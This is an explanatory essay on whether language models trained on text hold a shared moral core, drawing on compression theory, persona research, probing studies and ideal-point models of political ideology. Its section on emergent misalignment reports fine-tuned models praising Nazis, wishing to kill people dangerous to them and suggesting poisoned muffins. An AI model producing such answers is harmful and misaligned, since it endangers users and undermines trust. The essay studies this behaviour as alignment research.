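# Whether compressing many moral outlooks forces a shared underlying moral model

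## How predicting text becomes a way of compressing moral outlooks

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers make one by running a neural network over a huge collection of books, articles and forum threads and adjusting the network's numerical parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Commercial assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT start as base models and then go through post-training, which trains them to answer requests helpfully.

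Much of the training text carries moral judgment. People praise and blame, make excuses, and argue about what the rich owe the poor. An author's moral outlook is the pattern of moral judgments in that author's writing, and a language model that predicts millions of authors has to account for millions of overlapping outlooks. Some writers conclude that the language model must contain one moral model, with each author's outlook a small variation on it. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* comes close to that conclusion. It argues that predicting human text leaves a model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how concepts such as help and harm relate to one another. Whether any such conclusion follows depends on how prediction relates to compression.

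### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a document in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. The sender gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so that a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/8 takes three bits, because 8 = 2³; if further training raises its probability to 1/4, it takes two. The total over a whole document is the log loss, which developers minimise when they train a language model. A language model is therefore also a compressor, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) points out, provided that both parties have the model.

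Arithmetic coding turns probabilities into a message. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible next token, with widths equal to their probabilities. It keeps the segment for the token that occurs, divides that segment in the same way for the following token, and repeats this until the text ends. The message is a short binary number that identifies the final segment. Likely tokens leave a wider final segment, which takes fewer digits to locate.

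In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used existing language models as compressors. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, which are specialised formats for images and audio. However, the receiver also needs the model to decompress the data. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but when Delétang and colleagues included the model's parameters, the total was about fourteen times larger than the original. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that, strictly, the parameters should count.

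Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model plus the data encoded using that model. Ordinary training reduces only the data part, since developers fix the number of parameters in advance. A fixed size still limits what a network can store, which creates some pressure to compress, but that pressure is less direct than the slogan "prediction is compression" suggests. Delétang and colleagues also mention a method in which the sender transmits the training script instead of the parameters and the receiver repeats the training. Measured this way, even a very large network can have a short description.

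Why would compression pick out what different texts have in common? Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered with a thought experiment in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Take two datasets, X and Y. Compress each separately, then join them and compress the result. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint file comes out smaller than the two separate files together. Writing C for compressed length, the saving is

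C(X) + C(Y) − C(XY),

and Sutskever identified it with the structure that the two datasets share.

Now let X be everything one author has written and Y everything another has. Most of the saving from compressing them together will come from spelling, grammar and common knowledge about the world. Whatever the two moral outlooks share probably accounts for a small fraction of the bits saved, which limits what one can infer from a low loss. Goldberg and colleagues warn that when a compressor is turned back into a text generator, a good overall compression rate does not guarantee accurate predictions at each point. A model could likewise compress the whole corpus well and still predict poorly in the few sentences where authors pass moral judgment.

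### Inferring who is writing

Web text rarely comes with a reliable label stating the author's convictions, but the text itself reveals a lot about the author. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone. Such inferences help a model predict the rest of a text, which means the text can be encoded in fewer bits. For example, after three paragraphs that call meat-eating murder, the author's view of leather shoes is much easier to guess.

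*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this in a very simple case. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions which that author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles without labeling their authors, then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author, close to the one-third shares in the training data. If the two sets are equally large and have no proposition in common, a network that ignored authorship and drew from the pooled propositions would produce a pure A-type article only about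 once in a thousand tries.

Suppose that 60% of authors who begin a certain sentence go on to approve of an act and 40% go on to condemn it. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 needs about 0.97 bits on average to encode the verdict. A model that assigns 0.95 to approval needs about 1.77, because each condemnation then takes many bits to encode. A model that predicts a lukewarm verdict, which none of these authors writes, would do worst of all. In general, expected code length is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, a result restated in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025). Training therefore rewards a model for keeping the spread of views, and for narrowing it only when the earlier text shows which kind of author is writing.

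Real base models reproduce the opinions of different groups imperfectly. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained counterparts answer 59 survey questions about economics as if they were American respondents, sometimes from a stated group such as Republicans or Protestants. The base models' answers were closer to the human distribution in all 21 comparisons with the post-trained models. They also roughly reproduced which groups differ most from which, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their human size. On the stricter of the two error measures, they beat a uniform guess in only 11 of the 21 cases. The base models did not simply give one average citizen's answers for every group, though the shrinkage suggests that some pull toward the middle remains. Moral opinions may behave differently from opinions on economics.

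Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a recent statement of the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that a base model has to simulate characters to predict text well. For example, to continue a story in which David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job she is applying for, a model has to represent what David wants and what she does not know. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, and are unsure how completely it explains the behaviour of finished assistants. Their account does not settle whether a base model's many characters rest on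 one stored morality with adjustments.

### Looking inside the network

To find out which, researchers examine activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers can treat each list as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains the standard picture, in which certain directions in this space correspond to properties of the text. How far an activation extends along a direction reflects how strongly that property is present at that token.

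A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. When Andreas trained one on his toy network, it identified the author's type with 98% accuracy after only five propositions. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

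It is easy to read too much into principal components. The first principal component of a set of data points is the axis along which they spread out most around their average. Each later component is the axis of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. The procedure subtracts the average before finding these axes. Suppose three authors rate the wrongness of two acts from 0 to 10. All three give torturing animals a 9, while for eating meat they give 2, 5 and 8. The average is (9, 5), and subtracting it leaves (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3). The only principal component is disagreement about meat, and the shared verdict on torture remains only in the average.

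Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the procedure to personas. They had three post-trained models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, averaged the activations for each role, subtracted the mean across roles and computed the components. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. For one model, they fed the same answers through its base version and got nearly identical components, which suggests that the axes come from predicting text, although the post-trained version wrote the answers. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) centres the persona vectors in the same way, keeps the top three components, and trains a light probe for deception or sycophancy on those. A small number of components means that personas differ in a few main ways, but it doesn't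 measure how much they have in common, so it isn't direct evidence of a shared morality.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the inference from compression to a common morality runs as follows.

1. Training a model to predict text rewards it for compressing text.
2. Moral outlooks overlap, so that one author's judgments help to predict another's.
3. It is cheapest to store the overlap once instead of separately for each author.
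4. So a well-trained model holds a shared core, with each author's outlook a small variation on it.
5. So the model holds something like humanity's common ethic.

A shared core is whatever a model represents once and uses to predict many moral outlooks. The most literal version is a template, where the model stores a single list of verdicts and encodes each author's verdicts as deviations from it. Statistical models of people's preferences often have a similar structure, with a population term fitted to everyone and an individual term fitted to one person.

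Steps 1 and 2 are fairly safe, subject to the reservation about whether the model's parameters count toward the code length. Steps 3 and 4 are less certain. Whether one core with variations gives the shortest code depends on how the outlooks are distributed and how many bits it takes to describe each variation, and nothing so far justifies the word "small".

Step 5 follows from step 4 only with the further premise that what the outlooks share consists of moral verdicts. If the A-type and B-type sets in Andreas's encyclopedia have no proposition in common, there is nothing that all the authors believe. The network still gains by learning once which propositions go together and using that for every article, so it has a shared core in the sense of step 4. Andreas remarks that one should not expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to encode, as a whole, a belief about any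 proposition. Even storing widely accepted verdicts would not amount to a commitment to act on them. The Cosmos Institute essay, though optimistic, acknowledges that modelling norms is different from being subject to them, and that models "inherit all of us", including bad conduct.

The core can be understood in three ways, depending on what replaces the missing premise. On the first view, it is a common ethic, a set of moral verdicts that most outlooks accept. Defenders of this view may argue that human values are a natural abstraction, and John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* raises the question of whether they are. On the second, the core is a map of how outlooks differ that favours no position. On the third, it is general machinery for evaluation, with nothing specifically moral about it, and is as useful for predicting a restaurant review as a sermon.

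## The case that the shared core is a common ethic

Those who think the shared core is a common ethic can admit that people disagree a great deal. Two authors who disagree about abortion usually both accept that killing an innocent person is wrong and that people should control their own bodies. They differ over whether a fetus is a person and which principle should take priority. Authors rarely state the principles they share, because their readers already accept them, but those principles shape which arguments they use and which replies they expect. A network that predicts both authors would save bits by storing the shared principles once.

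Researchers can test this view. If a network's judgments about medical carelessness and tyranny depend on one stored core, then training it to give careless medical advice should also change its answers about tyranny. Those answers should stay the same if the network stores the two sets of judgments separately.

### Natural abstractions

The best-known argument for something like this view is alignment researcher John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth begins with a reason for doubt. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values, just as the people themselves do. But nobody could point to the part of the simulation that is their values. Wentworth calls the missing piece the embedding, meaning a specification of where in the model the values are, and predictive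 power doesn't supply it. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree".

In real image networks, however, researchers have found single neurons, or single directions in activation space, that respond to trees, although nobody designed them to. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of all the information about a thing that matters to anything far away from it, and that it changes little with what counts as far away. An oak's height and species make a difference to someone across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because random motion in the air wipes that information out. A network of limited size can't track molecules, so it does better by using the summary. Since the summary depends more on the world than on the network, different networks should arrive at the same one. Later work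 on "natural latents" tries to turn this into a theorem.

Wentworth then argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Even given such an embedding, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training would latch onto it and produce an aligned AI.

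The 70% figure is easy to misuse because Wentworth later narrowed the claim behind it. Replying to a review of the essay, he wrote that he was confident only that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions. He was "much less confident" about values themselves, because people across cultures disagree about them far more than about what counts as a tree. He added that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this distinction. If only the inputs are natural abstractions, then all outlooks judge the same sorts of things, such as persons and promises, and a network can store those concepts once. The outlooks could still reach different verdicts about them.

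His comparison with branching raises a second difficulty. No two oaks branch alike, and in another comment Wentworth explained that the natural abstraction is the distribution of branch lengths, counts and angles typical of a species. Applied to morality, this would mean that humans share a distribution of outlooks, which seems closer to a description of how they disagree than to a common ethic.

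Wentworth has a good answer to the cruder objection that moral concepts are too vague for a network to represent precisely. He compares a concept to a cluster of data points, whose centre and spread can be exact even when it is unclear whether a particular point belongs to it. Another commenter predicted that networks trained on different images would still disagree about edge cases of "tree", such as saplings and plastic Christmas trees. That disagreement hardly matters for trees, but it would matter in ethics, because the edge cases are what people argue about.

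### Moral functionalism

Moral functionalism, a theory of moral language that the philosopher Frank Jackson developed with Philip Pettit, suits the common-ethic view well. Jackson set it out at length in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He starts from folk morality, the network of principles that ordinary speakers rely on, mostly without stating them. Some of these principles link plain descriptions to moral ones, for example that intentional killing is normally wrong. Others link moral terms to each other, for example that people have a duty to respect one another's rights. Others link moral judgment to action, for example that someone who judges an act right normally has some motivation to do it.

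To get definitions out of this network, Jackson borrows a technique from Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Write all the platitudes as one long sentence,

T(right, wrong, fair, …),

and replace each moral term with a variable:

T(x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

"Right" then refers to whichever property fills the place of x₁ when the whole sentence is true, or nearly true. No moral term gets its meaning alone, just as one can't explain what a bishop is in chess without explaining how it moves, captures and fits into the rest of the game.

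Jackson was writing about human speakers, but his account applies fairly directly to language models. Text records many of the connections he describes, including which acts people call cruel, what else they infer about a cruel person, and what they do next. If moral terms get their meaning from such a network, then a model that has learned the network has learned much of what the terms mean, and has learned it as one connected structure instead of millions of private ones.

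The difficulty is that the training text records today's folk morality, whereas Jackson fixes the meaning of moral terms by the network of mature folk morality, which is what today's version would become after sustained debate and criticism. He expects a good deal of convergence but allows that it might fail, in which case different communities would mean different things by "right". A review posted under Wentworth's essay draws a similar distinction. The reviewer could not recognise human values "as defined and understood by an ideal philosopher" even after seeing ten examples. Human values as people actually use the term are much easier, since any model trained on language will pick them up, but the reviewer considered them a mess of contradictions. Predicting text rewards a model for learning the platitudes and their contradictions. It rewards learning where the platitudes would converge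 only to the extent that writers in the corpus themselves converge.

### Early evidence

In the first experiments, researchers looked for morality in the geometry of a network's internal vectors. Schramowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had used principal component analysis to find a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early language model from Google.

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, tried the same approach on newer models and a harder task. They used the wellbeing part of the ETHICS dataset, which has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. The task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, a new toothbrush either has soft bristles or hurts the speaker's gums. For each pair, Freire and colleagues put the scenarios into a prompt in both orders, took the difference between the resulting vectors, and found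 the principal components of those differences. With just the first component, they used the human labels only to decide which end of the axis meant "more pleasant".

That single axis, taken from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, picked the right scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, fine-tuned on the full set of labelled examples, reached 74.6%. Accuracy levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50 components, and using more than 100 didn't help.

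The earlier warning that subtracting the average can remove whatever everyone agrees on does not apply here, because the data points are scenarios instead of people. A verdict that everyone shares can therefore show up as a principal component. But the labels come from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, and nearly everyone dislikes sore gums. The result shows that a widely shared judgment about pleasantness is easy to read from the network. Pleasantness is only one part of ethics, and most moral arguments are about something else.

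### Emergent misalignment

The strongest current evidence comes from changing a model instead of examining it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw that nothing in the text pointed out. When the researchers then asked unrelated questions, the model praised Nazis, wished for the power to kill people who were dangerous to it, and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to someone fed up with her husband.

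The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the higher one after seeing the answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code alone doesn't cause it. Researchers now call the effect emergent misalignment. In a later study, researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

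The common-ethic view predicts this result. Flawed code and poisoned muffins have little in common except that most people disapprove of both. If fine-tuning a network on one leads it to produce the other, the network must already have represented them as related.

A further finding connects the effect to compression. A generally misaligned model consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data than one misaligned only in that domain, a result that the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* lists among the highlights of the field. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, could make a model give harmful answers in general, or give them only to medical questions and otherwise behave as before. Both changes fit the training data, which contains only medical questions. The second needs an extra condition, and if the network already has a single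 variable for harmfulness, the first is much shorter to describe.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. But Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps during fine-tuning on insecure code, and in the runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. So training does pass through a mostly narrow solution. Perhaps the general solution only helps a model reduce the last of its loss, which would fit both results, but nobody has shown this.

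The effect is also less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found that alignment fell in all four model families tested, though the two open ones were also above that size. Other researchers have induced the effect in much smaller models using different data and test questions, so the apparent size threshold may depend partly on the test.

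This evidence bears on base models only indirectly, because most of these experiments start from assistants, whose post-training has already rewarded good conduct across every topic. That training could have tied the topics together. Schreiber and Goldstein included base models, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base each showed the effect in only one of two runs. They also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. At least part of the connection between flawed code and murder may therefore come from post-training rather than from compressing human text.

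### How much the fine-tunes share

If one stored core lies behind emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets should disturb it in the same way. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, which gives a "misalignment direction". They compared the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and close to 0 for nearly all random pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions. The scores were mostly above 0.8.

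Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. Their datasets included unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos, and versions of the advice data rewritten as code with the same content. They averaged the cosine similarities over the network's layers:

| Base of the fine-tuned models | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
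|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

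The directions agree when the datasets share a conversational format and mostly differ when they don't. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. If both directions were the same stored sense of right and wrong, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

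They also found that the closer a question lay to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activation space, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.08 when they simply told models to act evil. So fine-tuning doesn't change moral behavior uniformly across questions, at least in these models.

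The row for aesthetic preferences poses a different problem for the common-ethic view. Training a model on tastes such as liking bad recorder music moves it in nearly the same direction as training it on dangerous medical advice, even though such tastes aren't moral failings. What the two have in common seems broader than ethics, which supports the view that the core is general machinery for evaluation.

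Some overlap is real, though. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025), Arturi, Zhang and colleagues found that different harmful datasets change a network's parameters in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model and ranked their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tune, and activations at those locations could partly substitute for one another. But probably no single feature controls misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers found several internal features that could each realign a misaligned model when strengthened.

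### Whether a direction is a short description

Suppose the shared direction were as clean as its first discoverers thought. Would that make the common ethic small? The question came up in the comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post arguing that humans' values are learnable only because evolution squeezed their motivation through a few narrow channels. The post relies on a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning what someone wants by watching them act. It says how many demonstrations m are enough:

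m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features that the person's goals depend on, γ measures how far ahead they plan, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand features about 21 billion. The post concludes that we should hope values have few dimensions.

One commenter offered emergent misalignment as evidence for a shared moral model. The commenter argued that if one or a few directions control everything from bad code to support for Hitler, then a very small subspace must underlie a model's understanding of morality, and presumably the structure of morality in the training text. The commenter also hoped for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in others.

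Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", and that this doesn't make elephants simple. Nobody could explain an elephant to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to someone who already has the concept. The same holds for goodness. The bound has the same limitation, since k is the number of features and doesn't include the bits needed to define them.

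The first commenter largely accepted this. The direction is a scale on which the model places things, and the concept itself must lie in the weights that connect the direction to everything else. Even so, the concept can't be enormous, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits in 8 gigabytes and stores information about much more than ethics. That limit is loose, since a direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, takes up only 10 kilobytes. The concept could therefore take up anywhere from 10 kilobytes to 8 gigabytes, a range of almost a million to one.

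The elephant objection weakens the case for a shared core less than it first seems to, because the compression argument allows a common ethic to be complicated. Suppose the ethic takes L bits to describe and n authors hold it. Storing it separately for each author takes nL bits, while storing it once takes L bits plus a few more for each author to refer to it. Sharing therefore saves close to (n − 1)L bits, so a network saves more when the description is longer.

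Finally, the first commenter suggested imagining a principal component analysis of goodness, which would take people's judgments of how good every possible action is and find the main axes along which they vary. The commenter expected fewer than ten axes to explain most of the variation, with general goodness first, followed by subtler and sometimes opposing ideas of goodness.

Such a result would be hard to interpret, as a small example shows. The three authors from the earlier example all rate the wrongness of torturing animals at 9 but split 2, 5 and 8 on eating meat. Suppose they also all rate lying for money at 7 and helping a stranger at 0. If each act is a data point with three coordinates, one per author, the first principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variation and is close to a plain average of the three authors' ratings. It looks like a common ethic, and it is one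 for torture, lying and helping strangers. But it captures almost none of their disagreement about meat, which falls into the remaining few percent. Adding more contested acts would reduce the first component's share of the variation, even though nobody's morals had changed.

The experiments so far have mostly used acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture, enslaving humanity or poisoning a husband. There is good evidence that models distinguish these from acts nearly everyone accepts, and that they do so with partly shared mechanisms. This evidence supports a common ethic that covers uncontested cases and may take a great many bits to describe. Showing that the core also includes a verdict on a contested question such as eating meat would require a different kind of evidence.

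## The case that the shared core describes how people differ

Once a model has learned a verdict that nearly everyone shares, encoding it takes almost no bits. If 99% of authors condemn an act, the model needs about 0.08 bits on average for each author's verdict, and learning more about the author can't save more than that. A verdict on a question that splits authors evenly takes a full bit unless the model can infer which side the author is on. People also write more about questions that divide them than about whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. So most of the bits that a trained model could still save on moral verdicts in a new document depend on who wrote it.

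A little information about an author can help predict many of the author's opinions, because opinions are correlated. Suppose that authors belong to two equally large camps with opposite positions on ten questions, and that each author follows the camp's position on each question with probability 0.9. A model that ignores the camps needs 10 bits to encode an author's ten verdicts. A model that accounts for them can use one bit to identify the camp and an average of about 0.47 bits for each verdict, or about 5.7 bits in total. It stores one record, shared across all authors, of which answers go together. That record helps equally with both camps and doesn't indicate which camp is right.

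On this view, the shared core is a set of axes along which moral outlooks differ, and the model predicts what an author will write by estimating the author's position on them.

### Ideal-point models

Political scientists have been making such maps from voting records for decades. An ideal-point model gives each legislator a position x on a line, called an ideal point. It gives each bill two positions, y for the outcome if the bill passes and n for the outcome if it fails. Legislators prefer outcomes close to their own position. In the common version with squared distances, and leaving out random error, a legislator votes yea when

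−(x − y)² > −(x − n)²,

which simplifies to

(y − n) · (x − (y + n)/2) > 0.

Only two facts about the bill therefore matter: the midpoint between its outcomes (the cutting point) and which side of it the yea voters are on. If the model places legislators on a plane instead of a line, the cutting point becomes a dividing line.

Here is an invented legislature with five members and four bills:

| Bill | Cutting point | Yea side | Ana (−2) | Ben (−1) | Cleo (0) | Dan (1) | Eve (2) |
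|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 0.5 | left | yea | yea | yea | nay | nay |
| Cut inheritance tax | −0.5 | right | nay | nay | yea | yea | yea |
| Ban private schools | −1.5 | left | yea | nay | nay | nay | nay |
| Abolish income tax | 1.5 | right | nay | nay | nay | nay | yea |

Ana and Eve oppose each other on every bill, yet the same line and four cutting points predict how both of them vote. The model contains no recommendation about how to vote. The ends of the line are also interchangeable, because if we multiply every position by −1 and swap "left" and "right", all twenty predictions stay the same.

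The model also compresses the votes. Four yea-or-nay votes can form 16 patterns, but the model allows only five, because the cutting points divide the line into five segments. Once the model has stored the bills, it can encode a legislator's whole record in about 2.3 bits instead of 4. With twenty bills it would need about 4.4 bits instead of 20.

Real legislators are less consistent. Poole's *NOMINATE* describes the best-known model of this type, which he and Howard Rosenthal developed in the early 1980s. The model allows for this inconsistency by adding random error to each legislator's preferences, then finds the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. For the US House of Representatives elected in 1996, a single dimension classified 88.1% of individual votes correctly. Part of that accuracy comes from lopsided votes, where guessing that everyone joins the majority also works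 well. The model does worse with legislators who hold an unusual combination of opinions. It classified only 75.6% of votes correctly for Dennis Kucinich, a strongly pro-labor Democrat who opposed abortion.

A later version, DW-NOMINATE, scores members of every Congress. According to Voteview's *About the project*, its main dimension has run from liberal to conservative through most of American history, and a second dimension captures differences within the parties over issues like slavery, currency and civil rights.

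### A political axis inside language models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for the same axis in three small chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b). They prompted each model for a statement by each of the 552 lawmakers of the 2019–21 Congress (including the president), ending each prompt with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations of every attention head, then trained a separate linear probe on each head to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. They fitted each probe on half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half.

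In each model, the best single head ranked the unseen lawmakers in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 or 0.86. Averaging the 32 best probes raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best heads reached only about 0.15. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better overall, which suggests the position lies along a direction.

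A model might have just memorized facts about famous politicians, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.80 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna, so what the probes had found was not specific to members of Congress.

They also tested whether this direction affects the models' writing. They added multiples of it to the activations of the best heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. Negative multiples made the essays more liberal and positive ones made them more conservative. The correlation between the multiple and the essay's slant, as rated by GPT-4o, was 0.61 for Llama and about 0.4 for the other two models. So one stored direction can help produce essays on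 both sides of an issue.

The direction also worked on events that took place after Llama's training data ended. Kim and colleagues gave the model a neutral summary of the ADVANCE Act, an American law promoting nuclear energy, and asked for an opinion. In the sample essays, the model supported the law whichever way they pushed it, but for different reasons. It praised the law for cutting emissions and helping communities harmed by pollution when pushed left, and stressed that the United States should not depend on Russia and China for energy when pushed right. The model could not easily have drawn these reasons from a list of stored verdicts, because it had never encountered the law.

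However, Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that steering along such directions affected liberal and conservative outputs unequally. The directions also worked better for detecting political bias than for simulating how people vote, which suggests that a model stores political ideology in several partly separate structures. These experiments used post-trained models, so the imbalance could come from the training text or from post-training.

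### Other countries and languages

A description of how Americans disagree may not fit other countries. When Kim and colleagues used their American probes on 411 political parties in other countries, the correlation with expert-coded left–right scores fell to 0.53. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries.

In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) trained new probes for the European Parliament. The data covered 695 members from the 1999–2004 term, with left–right scores that political scientists had computed from roll-call votes using the NOMINATE method. For each model, Nourji ranked the heads by how well they predicted ideology in Congress and again by how well they predicted it in the European Parliament, then compared the two rankings.

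| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, Congress of 2019–21 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Best head, European Parliament | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Correlation between the two rankings of heads | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The models represent European ideology less clearly. Congresses from the same years gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data doesn't explain this. The training data may contain less about most European members, many of whom appear mainly in languages other than English. But the attention heads that predict ideology best in one legislature tend to predict it best in the other too, so the models seem to represent both in many of the same heads.

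As a control, Nourji asked the models to spell American politicians' names backwards, a task with no political content, and probed for ideology again. The best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77, so much of what the probes detect is whatever a model recalls on seeing a famous name. The ranking of heads in this task correlated with the rankings from the political prompts at only 0.48 to 0.62. These lower correlations are the main evidence that the overlap between Congress and the European Parliament concerns politics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompts for the two legislatures are nearly identical, while the control prompt is completely different. A control that kept the wording and probed for something nonpolitical, such as age, would be more convincing.

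The comparison also concerns which heads predict ideology, but one head can encode American and European ideology along different directions. The negative correlations in Kim and colleagues' test suggest that the directions differ for some countries. Nourji didn't steer the models either, so the thesis can't show whether the European axis affects what they write.

Models' answers also support this view. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas in 14 languages and placed their answers on a political compass. Changing the language often moved a persona by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the personas usually kept their order. For example, a libertarian-left persona stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right. One would expect this if the models use a single political map and translation shifts positions on it.

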